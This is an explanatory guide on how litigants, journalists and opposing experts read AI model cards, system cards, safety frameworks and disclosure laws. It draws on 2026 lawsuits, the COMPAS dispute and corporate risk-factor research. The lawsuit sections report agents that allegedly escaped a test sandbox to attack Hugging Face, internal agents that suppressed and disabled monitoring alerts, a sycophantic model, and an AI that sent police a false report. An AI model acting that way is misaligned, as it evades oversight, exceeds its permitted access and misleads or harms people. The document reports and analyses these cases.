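# Writing AI documentation for litigants, journalists and opposing experts

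## AI documents, their readers and the legal terms

Companies that develop AI models publish documents about them and keep many more records internally. The published documents describe a model's training data, its test results, the dangers the developer looked for and what it did about them. Most of the formats are less than ten years old and were designed mainly for readers who wanted to choose a model, use it well or certify it. Adversarial readers, such as a lawyer suing the developer, an investigative journalist or an expert working for the other side, read the same documents to find errors, contradictions, omissions or admissions. Writing for adversarial readers means producing documents that stay accurate and useful when these readers compare them with everything else the company has written.

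### The documents a developer produces

A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions about a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, collection, cleaning, distribution and maintenance. They wrote for the people who make datasets and the people who choose among them, and thought that policymakers, consumer advocates and the individuals in the data might also find datasheets useful. On the advice of outside counsel, they replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual questions meant to bring out the same information "without requiring dataset creators to make legal judgments". They admit that a datasheet may expose its maker to legal risk, though they think the benefits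 clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages covering intended uses, uses to avoid, and test results broken down by groups such as age or sex. Its expected readers include engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use a card "to pursue remedies". This is about as close as the early proposals come to mentioning litigants. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading results. One of their two sample cards covers software that scores comments for toxicity, and shows that version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" while version 5 did better. They offer this as a reason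 to update cards with every release, but a lawyer would also see a dated record of a known fault and its repair.

Meta introduced the system card in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues) proposed it for products such as a social media feed, where several models pass results to one another. The card has a diagram of the parts, links to the model cards and a worked example, and is meant for developers, reviewers and curious users. OpenAI used the same name for a different kind of document, which it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. That system card sets out the model's safety problems, draws on tests by more than 50 outside experts and describes the safeguards. Both kinds are still in use. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 system cards from Meta, mostly explaining Facebook and Instagram to general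 users, alongside the safety reports of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft puts similar material into "transparency notes" and Google into model cards, and the paper found no common structure. For the most capable models, a system card now usually means the developer's report on behaviour, safety tests and safeguards at release.

Three other kinds of document deal with danger. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and the intended readers included governments and rival developers. Because a framework makes promises about future conduct, later readers can check whether the developer kept them. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much danger its models pose at a given time, and its natural readers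 are outside safety researchers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators write safety cases for a regulator that can refuse permission to operate.

European legislation created the training data summary, a public description of the data used to train a model. Unlike the other formats, it was intended partly for potential claimants, because lawmakers expected copyright holders to use it to enforce their rights.

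None of these documents contains everything the developer knows. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 21 studies of how such formats work in practice. They distinguish documentation from transparency, because a company may record a fact in an internal file and leave it out of what it publishes. Much of the trouble with adversarial readers starts with differences between the public and internal versions. In most of the studies reviewed, researchers observed practitioners writing and using documents, or examined published ones. The review has no category for tests on readers who want the document to fail.

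### The laws that require publication

Developers published most of these documents voluntarily at first, but four laws now require some of them. The two laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research service. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists transparency reports and incident reports among the other duties.
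- California's AB 2013 has also applied since 1 January 2026. It makes developers post documentation of the data behind generative AI systems open to Californians, including systems released as far back as 2022, as the legislative summary on CalMatters explains. It has already drawn a court challenge.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers will have to publish a transparency report on each model, and large ones a safety framework as well. Registration is open, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced an enforcement team on 17 November 2026.
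- The EU AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a training data summary and keep technical documentation for regulators. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to check. This arrangement is designed for official readers, but anyone can read a document on a public website. SB 53 also bans certain misleading statements about risk.

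California's SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A litigant therefore gets a description of what is missing and has good reason to think the original still exists. Incident reports go to the state and are harder for outsiders to get. In New York developers must file them within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law does not cover them. SB 53 also exempts California's incident reports from public records requests.

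### What current documents leave out

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% covered architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% dealt with interpretability, or how a model's outputs can be explained. The documents in the review used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a reader comparing two models can easily mistake a renamed topic for a missing one.

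They also had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, topic by topic, as detailed, superficial or absent. Well-known developers such as Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored around 80%, but most providers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 in all), followed by hallucination, or confident false statements (124), and child safety (116). These totals partly reflect the weighting, because each of those topics is worth four points out of 100. The 50 models could therefore lose up to 200 points on each, but only 50 on a one-point topic such as refusals. The grades also measure whether a topic is covered publicly, not whether the statements about it are true. An opposing expert could also point out that the paper's text gives 23 subsections while its table lists 36. The cost may be the most useful figure for a developer. Grading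 all 50 models cost under $3, so anyone can now search a company's documents for gaps at almost no expense.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined fewer cards in more detail in *Model Cards Revisited*. They used 26 guidelines on AI ethics and several other sources to list 43 things that a model's documentation ought to explain, then checked ten cards by hand. All ten described the quality of the training or evaluation. Six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model, and none explained the model's defences against outside attack. Earlier studies had singled out half of the ten cards for praise, so the sample is probably better than the field as a whole. However, these cards were for openly shared models, so we can learn little from them about the much longer system cards of the largest developers.

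### Two kinds of reader

How much a gap matters depends on who finds it. A cooperative auditor works with the developer's consent, usually for a fee, and checks the developer's records against an agreed standard. Such audits are becoming more formal. In 2026, California adopted laws that set standards for independent audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026).

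| | Cooperative auditor | Adversarial reader |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | To decide whether the records meet the standard | To win a case, establish a story or discredit the other side's evidence |
| Access | Internal records and the staff who wrote them, by agreement | Published documents and leaks, and in a lawsuit whatever the court orders |
| Questions | Is each required record there? Does it meet the criterion? | Which statement is wrong? Which two conflict? Who knew, and when? |
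| Response to a gap | Asks for the missing record in private | Treats its absence as evidence |

Some formats suit auditors very well. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) links items in its cards to particular provisions of the EU AI Act, then a draft. If the entry on capabilities and limitations is empty, an auditor knows which provision is at stake and can ask the developer to complete the entry before anyone outside learns of the gap.

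Outside readers usually have no one to ask about what a document leaves out. In 2024 a Stanford University research centre scored AI developers on how open they were about their models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4* gives the company zero on whether it disclosed any steps to augment its training data, because the scorers found no disclosure. A note adds that a developer who reports taking no such steps would earn the point. The scorers were not hostile, but they still had to count silence against the company. *AI System Disclosures*, from the NTIA, a US government agency, describes the same difficulty. When a document has plenty on a system's architecture and little on its training data, a reader may wonder whether the system explains the imbalance or whether executives chose it.

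An omission can mean that nobody ran the test, that the result was bad or dull, or that a lawyer cut the paragraph. Outside readers can't tell which, and an adversarial reader has every reason to argue for the worst explanation. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2018, though not with litigants in mind. They advise authors who cannot determine a risk to note that the team considered it and that it remains unknown.

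The same reader can move from one column of the table to the other. A state attorney general's office may read a safety framework to check compliance and later sue over it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties.

### The legal terms

An invented case shows how the main terms of US law relate to each other. A developer reports in a system card that its chatbot answered 98% of questions about drug doses correctly. The test used single questions, and an internal memo records that accuracy fell to 80% in long conversations. A user follows a wrong answer from late in a long conversation, falls ill and sues.

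The user's lawyer might first claim negligence, which means causing harm that a careful person would have foreseen by failing to take reasonable care. The bill text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses this vocabulary, stating that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the foreseeable risks", and New York's lawmakers adopted the same wording. The memo helps the user here because it shows that the developer foresaw the problem. A narrower claim is failure to warn, which means that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately warn users.

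A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Government agencies bring many of these cases, and under the federal standard they need not prove that the company meant to deceive. The 98% figure is correct, but it is open to this charge because it is a half-truth, an accurate statement that misleads by leaving something out. A reader of the card would naturally take the figure to cover ordinary use, including long conversations.

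The user's lawyer learns of the memo through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant records. The developer may object that the memo is privileged, meaning that it is a confidential communication with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. If an engineer wrote the memo to improve the product, sending a copy to the legal department will not normally protect it. If the engineer instead wrote it in confidence because a lawyer needed it to advise the company, the developer might be able to withhold it. The user's lawyer could still question the engineer under oath about the fall in accuracy, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts.

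The developer can also ask for a protective order, which lets the other side see confidential material but limits who may see it and how they may use it. Procope and colleagues imagined a similar arrangement for system cards, in which different readers would get different levels of detail because full detail might help an attacker. A protective order does this with a judge's authority, and it commonly gives access to the other side's expert witness. Ordinary witnesses mostly testify to what they saw or did, whereas an expert may offer opinions based on specialist knowledge. In this case the expert could compare the system card with the memo and the test logs, and explain to a jury what the 98% figure did not cover.

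## How litigants and journalists read a document

Adversarial readers usually take one sentence from a system card and compare it with what the company did, what it wrote later, what it told a regulator, or a fresh calculation from the same data. They seldom read the card from start to finish and form a view of it. Three lawsuits filed in 2026 and a journalistic investigation from 2016 give examples of each comparison.

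A quotation in a lawsuit has to help prove something. A plaintiff may use it to show that a statement was untrue or misleading (falsity), that the company was aware of the danger (knowledge) or that a careful company would have expected the harm (foreseeability). One sentence can help prove two of these, and sometimes it helps the company on one point while hurting it on another. The quotations from the three lawsuits come from complaints, the plaintiffs' opening accounts of their cases. The contents of a complaint are allegations until the defendant admits them or a court finds them true.

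### Comparing a promise with conduct

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July. Agents are programs that use a model to do tasks with little human direction. These agents ran on experimental models in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that, according to the state, around 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

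Bonta relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can sue over how OpenAI described its safeguards as well as over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls two assurances misleading to customers and the public. One is that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and tested them under constant oversight. The other is that its sandboxes were strong enough to stop a model from escaping and causing real-world damage.

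Bonta challenges the assurance about monitoring by alleging that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This account helps OpenAI on the question of what it knew, because a company can't choose to ignore an attack it hasn't heard of. But it also supports the claim that the assurance was false, because constant oversight should have caught hundreds of agents attacking another company.

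The state can point to the escape itself to counter the assurance about sandboxes. It also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. If so, someone who read about the safeguards in a system card could easily have assumed that they applied during testing too. Headwaters Wire reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring required by its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. This kind of claim is hard to answer because the company chose the standard itself. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has also complained that OpenAI did not follow its own framework.

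The exact words of the original assurances will matter a great deal. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta mostly paraphrases them, and "constant oversight" is the state's phrase. A single weekend without monitoring would disprove a promise of constant oversight, but it would do much less to undermine a statement that OpenAI monitors certain kinds of test with certain tools. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably look for that narrower wording in the assurances.

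OpenAI also described the attack differently from Bonta, calling it "unprecedented" when announcing it on 21 July, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a careful company can foresee something that has never happened before. Calling the attack "unprecedented" is therefore not much of a defence against the claim that it was foreseeable.

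Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) starts with OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." The state's lawyers describe advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. They object that the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong, so they are arguing that the advertisements are half-truths and therefore false. For contrast, they cite a study by the BBC and NPR in which chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events.

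That comparison is loose. The study asked several chatbots about news and pooled the results, so the 45% isn't ChatGPT's error rate on farm records or anything else in the advertisements. But to reply well, OpenAI would need its own error rates for the tasks it advertises.

These lawyers depend heavily on published material, partly because a company's own publications are often the firmest evidence a plaintiff has before discovery. In the Florida complaint, they allege OpenAI's public statements "upon personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", meaning they think it is true but have not witnessed it.

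Promises with numbers in them can seem easier to check than they are. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI that is smarter than humans. Florida alleges that the work received 1% to 2%, some of it on old hardware, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If the 1% to 2% is a share of a larger total from a later date, the shortfall is smaller than it appears. The allegation may still be right in substance, as OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period.

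### Comparing one document with a later one

Companies tend to disclose more after something has gone wrong. Bonta compares several of OpenAI's later disclosures with what the public had heard before. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the starkest example, the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. This is relevant to whether OpenAI's public statements were false, because anyone relying on the public figure would think there were about a third as many incidents as the state alleges.

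The two counts may differ because they use different end dates or definitions, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid more than 50 incidents. For example, an agent that disobeyed an instruction without leaving the sandbox might count as a loss of control on one list but not the other. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI had attached a date and a definition to each count. Bonta's office has a much smaller discrepancy in its own documents. Headwaters Wire notes that the complaint puts OpenAI's losses of control at "over 80" and the press release at "at least 80", so only the press release is right if the true number is exactly 80.

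Boone describes how Bonta uses two other disclosures. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both disclosures came after July, so they are better evidence of whether OpenAI's assurances about monitoring hold today than of what it knew then. Whether those assurances still hold matters because Bonta wants a court order governing future conduct, as well as a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

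Two accounts of the same event can also seem to conflict when they don't. According to Xinhua, OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. Each company presumably meant its own customers. An adversarial reader could still print the two statements side by side as a contradiction, which OpenAI could have prevented by adding one word to specify whose customers it meant.

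Bonta's office compared OpenAI's publications with its private response too. On 30 September it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for records that an agency can make before it sues. The California Attorney General describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that gave outsiders high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The state now also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the charge that the company "thwarted" the investigation.

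Vinyas (2026) argued in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that if OpenAI did stonewall the investigation, it is hard to believe that the company publishes statements about the importance of transparency in good faith. But an outsider can't easily tell refusal from delay, because companies often negotiate for weeks over the scope of a subpoena, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving this one.

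OpenAI says publicly that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address the problem. In the fuller statement that Smalley quotes, the company lists a detailed technical report, an independent report that it commissioned and published, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing misalignment (behaviour that departs from what an AI's developers intended). It says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. It also objects that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

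Most of OpenAI's press statement concerns what the company did after the attack. The statement does not defend the earlier assurances about monitoring and sandboxes, though OpenAI may well defend them in court. The point that every major lab has identified the same challenge is a reasonable objection to selective enforcement, but a plaintiff can also use it to argue that the challenge was foreseeable.

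Florida's lawyers also compared two versions of a settings page. OpenAI once described ChatGPT's memory feature as making it "more helpful as you chat". The page now refers to "more relevant and personalized" responses, according to a footnote in the complaint. This may mean nothing, since companies often rewrite settings pages. But if there is no dated reason for the change, a plaintiff can suggest that OpenAI stopped believing the first version. US rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier fault, with exceptions, but those rules don't apply to journalists.

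A later admission is more useful to a plaintiff than a change of wording. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o, which had become too eager to please its users. If OpenAI was advertising ChatGPT as reliable at the time, the statement helps show that the advertising was false. It also sets a date by which the company knew of the fault. The more serious charge, that OpenAI designed the model to behave that way, needs other evidence.

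Once a passage has worked in one complaint, other lawyers can reuse it. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints that eight states announced against the company on 14 October 2026. The states had coordinated and shared counsel. Florida also borrowed from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary aloud to a jury. Florida's complaint quotes the diary line "Making the money for us sounds great and all" to show that OpenAI's leaders wanted profit.

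### Quoting a warning as proof of knowledge

A plaintiff can also use a statement that everyone agrees is true. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to stop the development of the most advanced AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the defendants' own warnings about catastrophe, followed by the comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The nonprofits quote these warnings to show that the defendants knew of the danger and that the harm was foreseeable, and their case depends on the warnings being correct.

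The quotations vary a lot in quality:

- Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not exist until that December, so this is at best indirect evidence of what the company knows about its current models.
- Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" dates from 2014 and has the same weakness.
- Google DeepMind researchers wrote that advanced AI could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits cite an article in *Fortune* for this rather than the paper, which makes it easier for Google to argue that they have lost the context.
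- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25% in 2025. This is recent and specific, but it is a personal estimate about AI as a whole.
- Anthropic's amended registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, is dated 10 November 2026. It warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

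The registration statement is probably the best evidence of knowledge on the list. It is a formal statement by the company, it was two days old, and the nonprofits could cite the page. Securities law penalises companies for leaving serious risks out of these documents, so Anthropic had little choice about including a warning like this one. A warning written to protect a company from its investors can also help people who are suing it for other reasons.

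Still, knowing that AI might cause a catastrophe is different from knowing that a particular model has a particular fault. The memo in the invented case about drug doses was damaging because it was specific. The nonprofits cite recent incidents to make their general warnings more concrete, including one in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library and another in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents mainly help to show that harm was foreseeable, since a company can hardly call a type of harm unexpected after it has happened several times. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted on 13 November that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

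In the California complaint, Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he puts this next to the company's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes. The warnings and assurances together are worse for OpenAI than either would be alone, because the warnings suggest that it understood the danger and the assurances are what it told people about its defences.

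PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports the state's claim that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Internal warnings are usually more dangerous for a defendant than public ones, because they tend to be about a specific product and to have a date, an author and a recipient. A litigant or journalist who reads one is likely to ask what the recipient did about it.

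Deleting the warnings would still be unwise, because silence would invite a claim for failure to warn. The quotations in these complaints are damaging mostly because the plaintiffs put them next to the company's conduct. A warning is harder to use this way when it comes with an accurate account of what the company did about the risk, though someone can always quote the warning and omit the account.

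### Recomputing a result with a different measure

Journalists can't issue subpoenas, but they can use public records laws, and some do their own calculations with what they get. The best-known example in AI is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Courts in several US states used such scores in decisions about people's liberty. The vendor, Northpointe, had published a study in 2009 that put the program's accuracy at 68%, with 67% for Black men and 69% for white men.

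In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica asked instead who suffered from the mistakes. They obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched the scores with later arrests. They treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which produced four counts for each group.

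| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and found that COMPAS had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, labelling 48% of white reoffenders lower risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

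Northpointe replied in July 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. They argued that ProPublica was wrong to start from whether defendants had reoffended, because a judge sees the score before anyone knows that and needs to know how far to trust it. They instead counted how many defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend. The count was 805 out of 2,174 for Black defendants (37%) and 349 out of 854 for white defendants (41%). By this measure, a higher-risk label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants.

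ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correct figures from the same 805 people, but they divided by different totals. ProPublica divided by everyone who did not reoffend, so its figure is the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend gets the wrong label. Northpointe divided by everyone with a higher-risk label, so its figure is the chance that a higher-risk label in front of a judge is wrong.

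It would be natural to hope for a better program that satisfies both sides. Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why this generally can't happen, using an identity that links the measures:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's figure is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, so Northpointe's figure is 1 − PPV. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled lower risk, and p is the share of the whole group who reoffend. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

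If COMPAS had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The gap comes entirely from the difference in p. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because the data can't settle that. The data also omit crimes that never led to an arrest, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, p itself is misleading.

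ProPublica published its data and code, so others could check its work too. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had applied the two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. The error raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from about 36% to 45%. It distorted the predictive values Northpointe had relied on, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates in ProPublica's main finding.

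Northpointe's 2009 accuracy figures could be sound and still not show readers how differently the errors fell on the two groups. If the company had printed the four counts for each group and its reasons for preferring one measure, ProPublica could still have disagreed with the choice but would have had much less to expose. Plaintiffs and reporters now check other parts of AI documentation in a similar way. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, objected to safety scores based on single messages, and journalists have searched training datasets for pirated books.

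### The questions these readers bring

A developer can put most of these readers' questions to its own draft before anyone else does:

- Did the company do what this sentence promises on every occasion, including during internal testing? If there were exceptions, where did it list them?
- Which internal record supports the statement, and who could defend it under oath?
- What exactly counts as an "incident", a "customer" or a "loss of control", and up to what date?
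- What is this percentage a percentage of?
- Has the company given a regulator, a court or its investors a different figure?
- What did the previous version of the page claim, and why did someone change it?
- Who knew about this danger, when did they find out, and what did they do next?
- Which tests did the company run and not report?
- Would another reasonable measure, applied to the same data, make the result look worse?
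- Where the document is silent, did nobody look, or did somebody decide to leave it out?

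## How specific to be: evidence from company filings

A developer that wants to answer adversarial readers in advance has to decide how much detail to give. "The model may make mistakes" is hard to disprove, but users learn nothing from it. A sentence with a date, a sample size and an error rate is more useful, and a lawyer can check every part of it.

The best evidence on this choice comes from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They follow a standard order, and researchers can download decades of them from a public database. Since December 2005, most companies have had to include a section on "risk factors", the main things that could go wrong. Companies know that shareholders may sue if the share price falls, and that the shareholders' lawyers will search this section for warnings that were vague, false or missing.

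Researchers can also measure how a report affects investors and analysts. If it contains news, the share price should move and trading volume should rise in the days around its publication. Analysts who read it should judge the company's risks more accurately. If investors overlook something important, the price should move later, when the news comes out some other way. These measures indicate whether well-informed readers learned anything from a warning, but they can't show that it was true or complete.

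### Whether readers learn from warnings

Critics expected little from the risk factors in company filings. An analyst told Reuters in 2005 that they were "almost meant not to be read, or relied upon". Companies do not have to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost, so they can list every risk they can imagine. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 2009 report in which the gunmaker Remington Arms warned that weather and "other Acts of God" might destroy its inventory.

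One study tested the criticism that companies all copy out the same list of risks, using 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008. The average risk section had 4,902 words, about a tenth of the whole report. The study counted more than 300 risk-related key words, sorted into five groups that included financial, legal and tax risk. Companies that already looked riskier wrote more, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. The counts would not have matched companies' circumstances in this way if every company had been copying the same list.

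Campbell and colleagues then isolated the part of each section that they couldn't predict from the previous year's section and the company's situation. Where this part was larger, the share price tended to do worse around the filing date and to be more volatile over the following year. After allowing for the extra risk, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell the shares was also smaller, which suggests that insiders and experts had less of an advantage over everyone else. So even risk sections full of generic text contained some information, though counting words can't show whether more specific sections would contain more.

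*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times in each risk section, then divided the total by the section's word count. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence that names neither the segment nor the supplier. The average section had about five such items per 100 words. Accounting students also rated 94 sections by hand, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, which suggests that the software captures much, but far from all, of what people mean by "specific".

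In 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around filing when the risk section was more specific. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of 4% and raised trading volume by about 2%. To check whether companies that write more specifically simply have more volatile share prices, Hope and colleagues applied each company's 2006 score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, when the SEC did not yet require a risk section. The effect disappeared.

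Dates and sums of money had the clearest effects, while the names of people, places and organisations had no statistically significant effect as a group. An AI developer with limited space should probably prioritise how often a failure occurred, in how many tests and when, over the names of the tools or partners involved.

Specific risk sections seem to help analysts too. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to publish an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic valuation of each company. A wide range implies that the share price could end up far from the central figure. Hope and colleagues compared 260 cases in which the company's risk section was among the most specific with 367 in which it was among the vaguest. Wide ranges tended to precede large errors in the central valuation in the specific group, but there was no reliable relationship in the vague group. Of the findings on filings,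 this is the closest to how a safety researcher uses a system card to judge how badly things could go. However, it comes from a single bank and a fairly small sample.

A more serious problem for AI developers is that the effects on prices and trading appeared only among companies that reported no spending on research and development. Hope and colleagues used research spending as a sign that a company had secrets to protect, and companies with such spending also wrote less specific warnings. AI developers spend heavily on research, so they belong to the group in which the study found no benefit. This is a reason not to expect much from a system card whose numbers have mostly been redacted. It isn't proof that specificity is useless to companies with secrets, because the difference between the two groups was statistically significant only for trading volume.

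Investors can also check a warning against audited accounts in a standard format, and the share price reflects what thousands of other readers think. Someone who reads in a system card that a model "rarely" assists with cyberattacks has no equivalent price to consult, and another developer may define the same test differently. Specificity could therefore matter more in AI documents than in filings, because the developer has to supply the context as well as the figure. We can't use share prices to test this, but it would still be sensible to put the definition of the test, the number of attempts and the previous model's result next to each figure.

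### Boilerplate and changes of wording

Annual reports have become less specific over time. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013 and found that the median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. A sentence counted as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common among all companies that year, and as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report. In the median report, 29% of the words were in boilerplate sentences and well over half were in sticky ones.

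Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text into 150 topics. Three of them accounted for almost all the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets. New rules had required companies to write more about each one. Companies often used more boilerplate to comply with rules that were less relevant to them. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any one result in such a broad study.

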